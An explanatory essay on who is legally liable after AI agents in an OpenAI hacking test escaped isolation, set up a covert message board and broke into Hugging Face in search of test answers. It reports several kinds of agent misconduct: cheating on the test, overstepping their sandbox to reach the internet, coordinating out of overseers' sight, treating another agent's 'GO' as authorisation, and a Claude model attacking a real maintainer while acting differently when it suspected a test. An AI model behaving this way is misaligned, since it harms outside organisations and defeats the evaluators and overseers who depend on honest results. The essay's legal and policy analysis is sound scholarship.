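The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. According to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), the test contains 898 real software flaws, and an agent has to turn each one into a working attack. OpenAI uses such tests to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. For this test, it ran the agents on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. It also made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and left out the filters that protect its public products. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it did both to estimate the models' maximum ability.

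A longer account from August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives the order of events:

- In May, during training, agents found ways to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw signs of both late that month.
- On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing, but the managers in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant.
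- By 8 July the agents had restored the message board and their internet access. Over the next few days they entered Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test.
- On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the break-in the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose system it was. According to California's later lawsuit, which YAC News summarises, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

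The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but they kept looking for a better one because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, although OpenAI's version had no such check.

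Some agents described the attack in their written reasoning as "clearly unethical" and withdrew. Another wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused, but resumed when a different agent posted "GO". It treated this message as authorisation, although no person had given any.

### Other developers and the UK test

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. By late September the number of incidents had risen to four, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), and Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" after a model reached the internet during a test and hacked another company (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). Outside researchers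 also found two incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents took over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July with its cyber safeguards off and internet access on, so the model did not have to escape from anything. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted.

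In October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described the institute's replay of the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. When asked separately, it often called such an attack harmful. These results weaken the excuse that the model mistook a real target for a simulated one. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so the drop in attacks may overstate their improvement. Anthropic's own assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

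If the maintainer had suffered a loss, the obvious defendants would have been the institute, which chose the internet access and the safeguards, and Anthropic, which trained the model.

### What people chose and what the agents did

OpenAI had set a level of autonomy for its agents. Each was to work alone, in isolation, on the software it was given. The agents exceeded that level, which is a problem for any version of the design view that equates a system's autonomy with what its designers intended. SAE International defines a car's level of automation by the manufacturer's intention. By that rule, the break-in would not have changed the agents' level, so such a definition would be of little use to Hugging Face.

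But people at OpenAI had also chosen the goal, the tools, the safeguards and the network connections. The break-in had causes in both the models and their surroundings, and OpenAI planned only some of those causes.

| | OpenAI planned it | Nobody planned it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the models** | Skill at attacking software | A tendency to cheat and to persist with impossible tasks |
| **In their surroundings** | A hacking test without the usual filters | Weaknesses in the software isolating the agents |

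The property view draws attention to the tendency to cheat. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have strengthened the tendency. The tendency was therefore both a property of the model and an unintended result of OpenAI's work.

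After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. In the best case, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The reduction may not hold outside the test, but it supports the design view because it suggests that OpenAI could have greatly reduced the danger without retraining the model.

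An agent's autonomy can depend on who else is present. Feng and colleagues let one AI agent count as another's user, so the agent that waited for "GO" arguably had an approver in another AI agent. This is a good reason to require a human approver.

### Whose intent would count

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but only if the defendant did so knowingly or intentionally. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Act when the "actor" is an autonomous agent.

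According to the companies' own statements, the agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission and took information, and Hugging Face then had to rebuild machines and hire investigators. Those facts cover most elements of the offence, but in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* the software developer Laurie Voss, who is not a lawyer, argues that intent is missing (Voss, 2026). Even the parts of the law that cover reckless damage require intentional access first, so nobody can commit the crime through carelessness alone.

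Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "pretty hard" for a prosecutor to attribute the agents' aims to OpenAI. The law holds people responsible for what they get an innocent party to do, as when someone orders a dog to attack, but only if they intended it. There is no sign that anybody at OpenAI intended the agents to break in.

A case could instead rely on what OpenAI's own people knew. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, meaning "substantially certain the crime would occur" when it built or prompted the system (eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026)). That is a very demanding test, because American law often treats substantial certainty as equivalent to intent, while recklessness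 usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Under the usual meaning, the signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would matter much more, though a prosecutor using the hacking law would still have to prove intentional access.

Some lawyers are less doubtful. Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's 1990 hacking law. Parliament may have to decide whether to make it an offence to carelessly or recklessly release a system that can do such harm.

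Voss recounts an odd precedent from Switzerland. An art collective gave a program $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random things from darknet markets, and in 2015 it bought ten ecstasy pills. The police seized the program, kept the drugs, returned everything else after three months and charged nobody. The artists surely had a better idea than OpenAI of what might happen, because they had chosen to send their program to darknet markets.

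A civil case may bring the question of knowledge to court. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California, partly under the state's own law against unauthorised computer access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. But OpenAI could have known that agents were breaking rules inside the company without knowing that they would attack another one, and LASST will probably have to connect the two.

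### If an employee had done it

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. Under vicarious liability, Hugging Face would not have had to show that OpenAI's managers were careless. "When an AI agent does it, the law treats it very differently," he wrote in the Transformer newsletter, adding "at least for now".

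An employer is not liable for everything its staff do. Voss reports Weil's example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles customers too roughly at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents look more like the rough bouncer, because they used means OpenAI had forbidden to pursue the goal it had set.

Some agents drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged" from its original challenge. OpenAI could therefore dispute the comparison to a bouncer, since these agents acted more like one who had left his post. But the group was still trying to pass OpenAI's test, just as a bouncer who leaves the door to help a colleague throw someone out is still working for the club.

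The comparison fails in law for the simpler reason that the agents are not legal persons. Legislators could make the company liable for an agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, without making the agent a legal person.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Until they do, Hugging Face or another victim would have to show that the developer itself was careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

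B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability.

Suppose a developer is planning a hacking test for AI agents. All the numbers here are invented. Without further precautions, there is a 2% chance that the agents will break into another company and cause $30 million of harm, so the expected harm is $600,000. The developer considers monitoring the agents and also building them a separate network.

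| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a break-in | Expected harm prevented | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, with automatic alerts | $200,000 | Falls from 2% to 0.2% | 1.8% × $30 million = $540,000 | Yes |
| A separate network as well | $2 million | Falls from 0.2% to 0.1% | 0.1% × $30 million = $30,000 | No |

The result depends heavily on the probability of a break-in, for which nobody has good figures. Suppose no break-in of this kind had ever happened and a reasonable developer would put the chance at 0.02%. If monitoring would cut this to 0.002%, it would prevent only $5,400 of expected harm, so a developer that did not spend the $200,000 on it would not be negligent.

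The first incident matters because it makes later ones easier to foresee. Calo told AFP that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent, but that companies in later cases could not. Proving that someone could have anticipated such an attack "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", he said. A reasonable developer must now use a higher P in the formula.

OpenAI may not be able to use even the lower one. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and OpenAI researchers were among the sixteen people who wrote the paper introducing ExploitGym, published that month. According to Voss, one OpenAI model in that paper captured 210 answers, but only 120 counted, because it got the other 90 through flaws it was not supposed to use. This was a warning that agents look for other routes, though not quite a warning that they would attack a company outside the test.

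That difference may not help OpenAI, because foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, and the harm here was agents entering somebody's systems without permission. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that a new or obscure chain of events should not defeat a negligence claim.

There would also be disputes over how difficult precautions were to take and how well they would have worked. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs, so it seems it could easily have done the same in this test, but it did not. It says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

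The missing filters are harder to judge because filters would have defeated the purpose of the test, and that loss counts against them under the formula. Some people compare the test to a crash test, where engineers may have good reason to remove a car's brakes. But carmakers crash their cars on a closed track, and monitoring the agents would not have spoiled the measurement. A victim's lawyer would therefore probably do better to focus on the monitoring and isolation than on the filters.

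Victims may not have to explain how the model works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says a court could infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)). The inference is strongest when such events rarely happen without carelessness. Four major developers have disclosed break-ins, and each will want to argue that careful companies have them too.

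### The case for strict liability

In the invented example, a developer that pays for monitoring has done enough to avoid a negligence claim. A 0.2% chance of a break-in remains, and other companies bear the expected harm of $60,000. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

Strict liability would make the developer pay for that remaining harm. The developer would take the same precautions here, buying the monitoring but not spending $2 million to avoid an expected $30,000. But it might cancel the test. If the test is worth $50,000 to the developer after all its costs, the developer has no reason to cancel under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $60,000 for harm, so it would do better to cancel the test or find a safer version.

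The law already applies strict liability to some activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Weil cites blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, and would add developing the most advanced AI. Porcaro (2026) makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Weil also wants compulsory insurance from the moment a company starts using a model internally. A rule that began at a product's launch would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

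Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the situation, in remarks to Tucker, to a tiger's owner leaving the cage unlocked. He meant that OpenAI would be responsible if it knew what its models could do and failed to restrain them. The comparison implies more responsibility for developers than he suggests, because the owner of an escaped tiger is normally liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked.

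Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence claims to push companies towards better testing and controls anyway, much as they have in computer security. But courts impose strict liability for blasting, which is also useful, so usefulness alone does not rule it out for AI.

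A stronger objection is that making developers pay for every accident in a safety test might lead them to cancel tests worth running. OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out how dangerous its models were, and the public benefits from that knowledge more than OpenAI does. Strict liability partly corrects this problem, because a developer would also have to pay for accidents after release and would want to discover the danger first. A negligence rule gives a developer a reason not to look too closely, because worrying test results could later help to prove that it was careless.

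Neither rule settles how to divide liability. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The model's developer, the company that built the agent and the user could each be a defendant. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but others should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

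### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Two Yale law professors had proposed a way around the problem of intent before any of these incidents. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024), they argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, companies could therefore escape it by using AI. They suggest two remedies, both of which the law already uses for people and companies:

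- **Ascribed intention.** Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- **Objective standards of conduct.** Where a law requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had acted reasonably.

Under this approach, the question about the break-in would be whether OpenAI's people took reasonable care, rather than what anyone there knew or wanted. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Stricter duties would also carry over, so a company that used AI to manage people's money as a trustee would owe them the highest standard of care.

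Ayres and Balkin base their justification on moral autonomy, or something close to it. The law often requires proof of a guilty mind because stricter rules could deter people from innocent and valuable activities. The US Supreme Court gave this reason in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), when it required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker understood the effect of the words. Ayres and Balkin argue that present AI programs have neither "individual autonomy nor political liberty", so the programs have no such freedom for the law to protect.

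That reply works better for damages than for crimes. The program has no liberty to lose, but the criminal defendant would be an engineer or a company. Sending an engineer to prison for hacking because she failed to take reasonable care would remove a protection that exists for people like her. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is much more attractive for defamation and copyright, the two applications they work through, because those mostly concern money.

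*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also gives a reason to doubt the premise. It cites experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the paper separates an entity's status as a legal person from the attribution of its conduct, which "can operate without status". A court could therefore find that agents broke in intentionally and attribute that conduct to a company, without treating the agents as legal persons.

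The records from July support them to some extent. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then continued. If a human hacker had written such a note, a prosecutor would want to use it as evidence. The note does not prove that the agent understood it was doing wrong or had values of its own, but the legal question may not depend on either.

The two proposals would often lead to the same defendant, and they differ most over accidents. Suppose one agent deletes a company's files through a foreseeable mistake, and another deletes them to hide its cheating. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would treat both deletions as intended. Gervais and Nay's proposal could distinguish them, which seems fairer, but a court would need to interpret the agents' reasoning. An objective standard is easier to apply and is probably the better choice for a claim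 about money. Voss agrees with attributing an agent's conduct to the humans behind it, but notes that the laws to do so do not yet exist.

### The political response

Hugging Face was the obvious company to test these theories in court, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not sue for the time being. He did not believe OpenAI had meant harm. He asked it instead for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported the demands. Weil pointed out that little stood in the way of a lawsuit, because OpenAI had identified itself, admitted in writing that it had reduced the safeguards, and could afford to pay.

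Others have sued in Hugging Face's place. LASST bases its claim partly on the time and money it spent responding to the incident, a much less direct loss than Hugging Face's. It wants a court order against OpenAI's practices. California's ban on the autonomy defence should stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted by themselves.

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued the company on 16 November, alleging that its failure to contain its agents had created a public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but publicly reported only 27 incidents. California wants penalties of $2,500 per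 violation from each of two OpenAI entities, as well as restitution and a court order to end the nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. That may be true, but it would also support California's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI, but under these a developer has to report only "critical safety incidents", such as those that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-in, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks*.

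Federal officials have disagreed more about what to do than about who is responsible. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told Congress in September that autonomous attacks were "the new frontier". He suggested that the bureau would pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, which would exclude all the developers involved here. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Hugging Face breach was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*).

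Bessent also told lawmakers that he opposed giving AI companies a "liability exemption", which he said they were asking for. Tucker does not identify the companies or the terms they wanted, but expects a dispute like the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The comparison does not favour the companies, because Section 230 protects a website from claims over other people's words, and nobody outside OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. An exemption would also remove developers' financial reason to take precautions just when the incidents had shown that precautions were needed. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is still an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

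Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, want to answer it in the opposite way. On 1 October they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack into other people's systems. If Congress passed it, a victim might no longer need to compare the agent with an employee. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) points out that this approach depends on knowing which company is behind an agent. Hugging Face did not know that for five days, and found out only because OpenAI told it.
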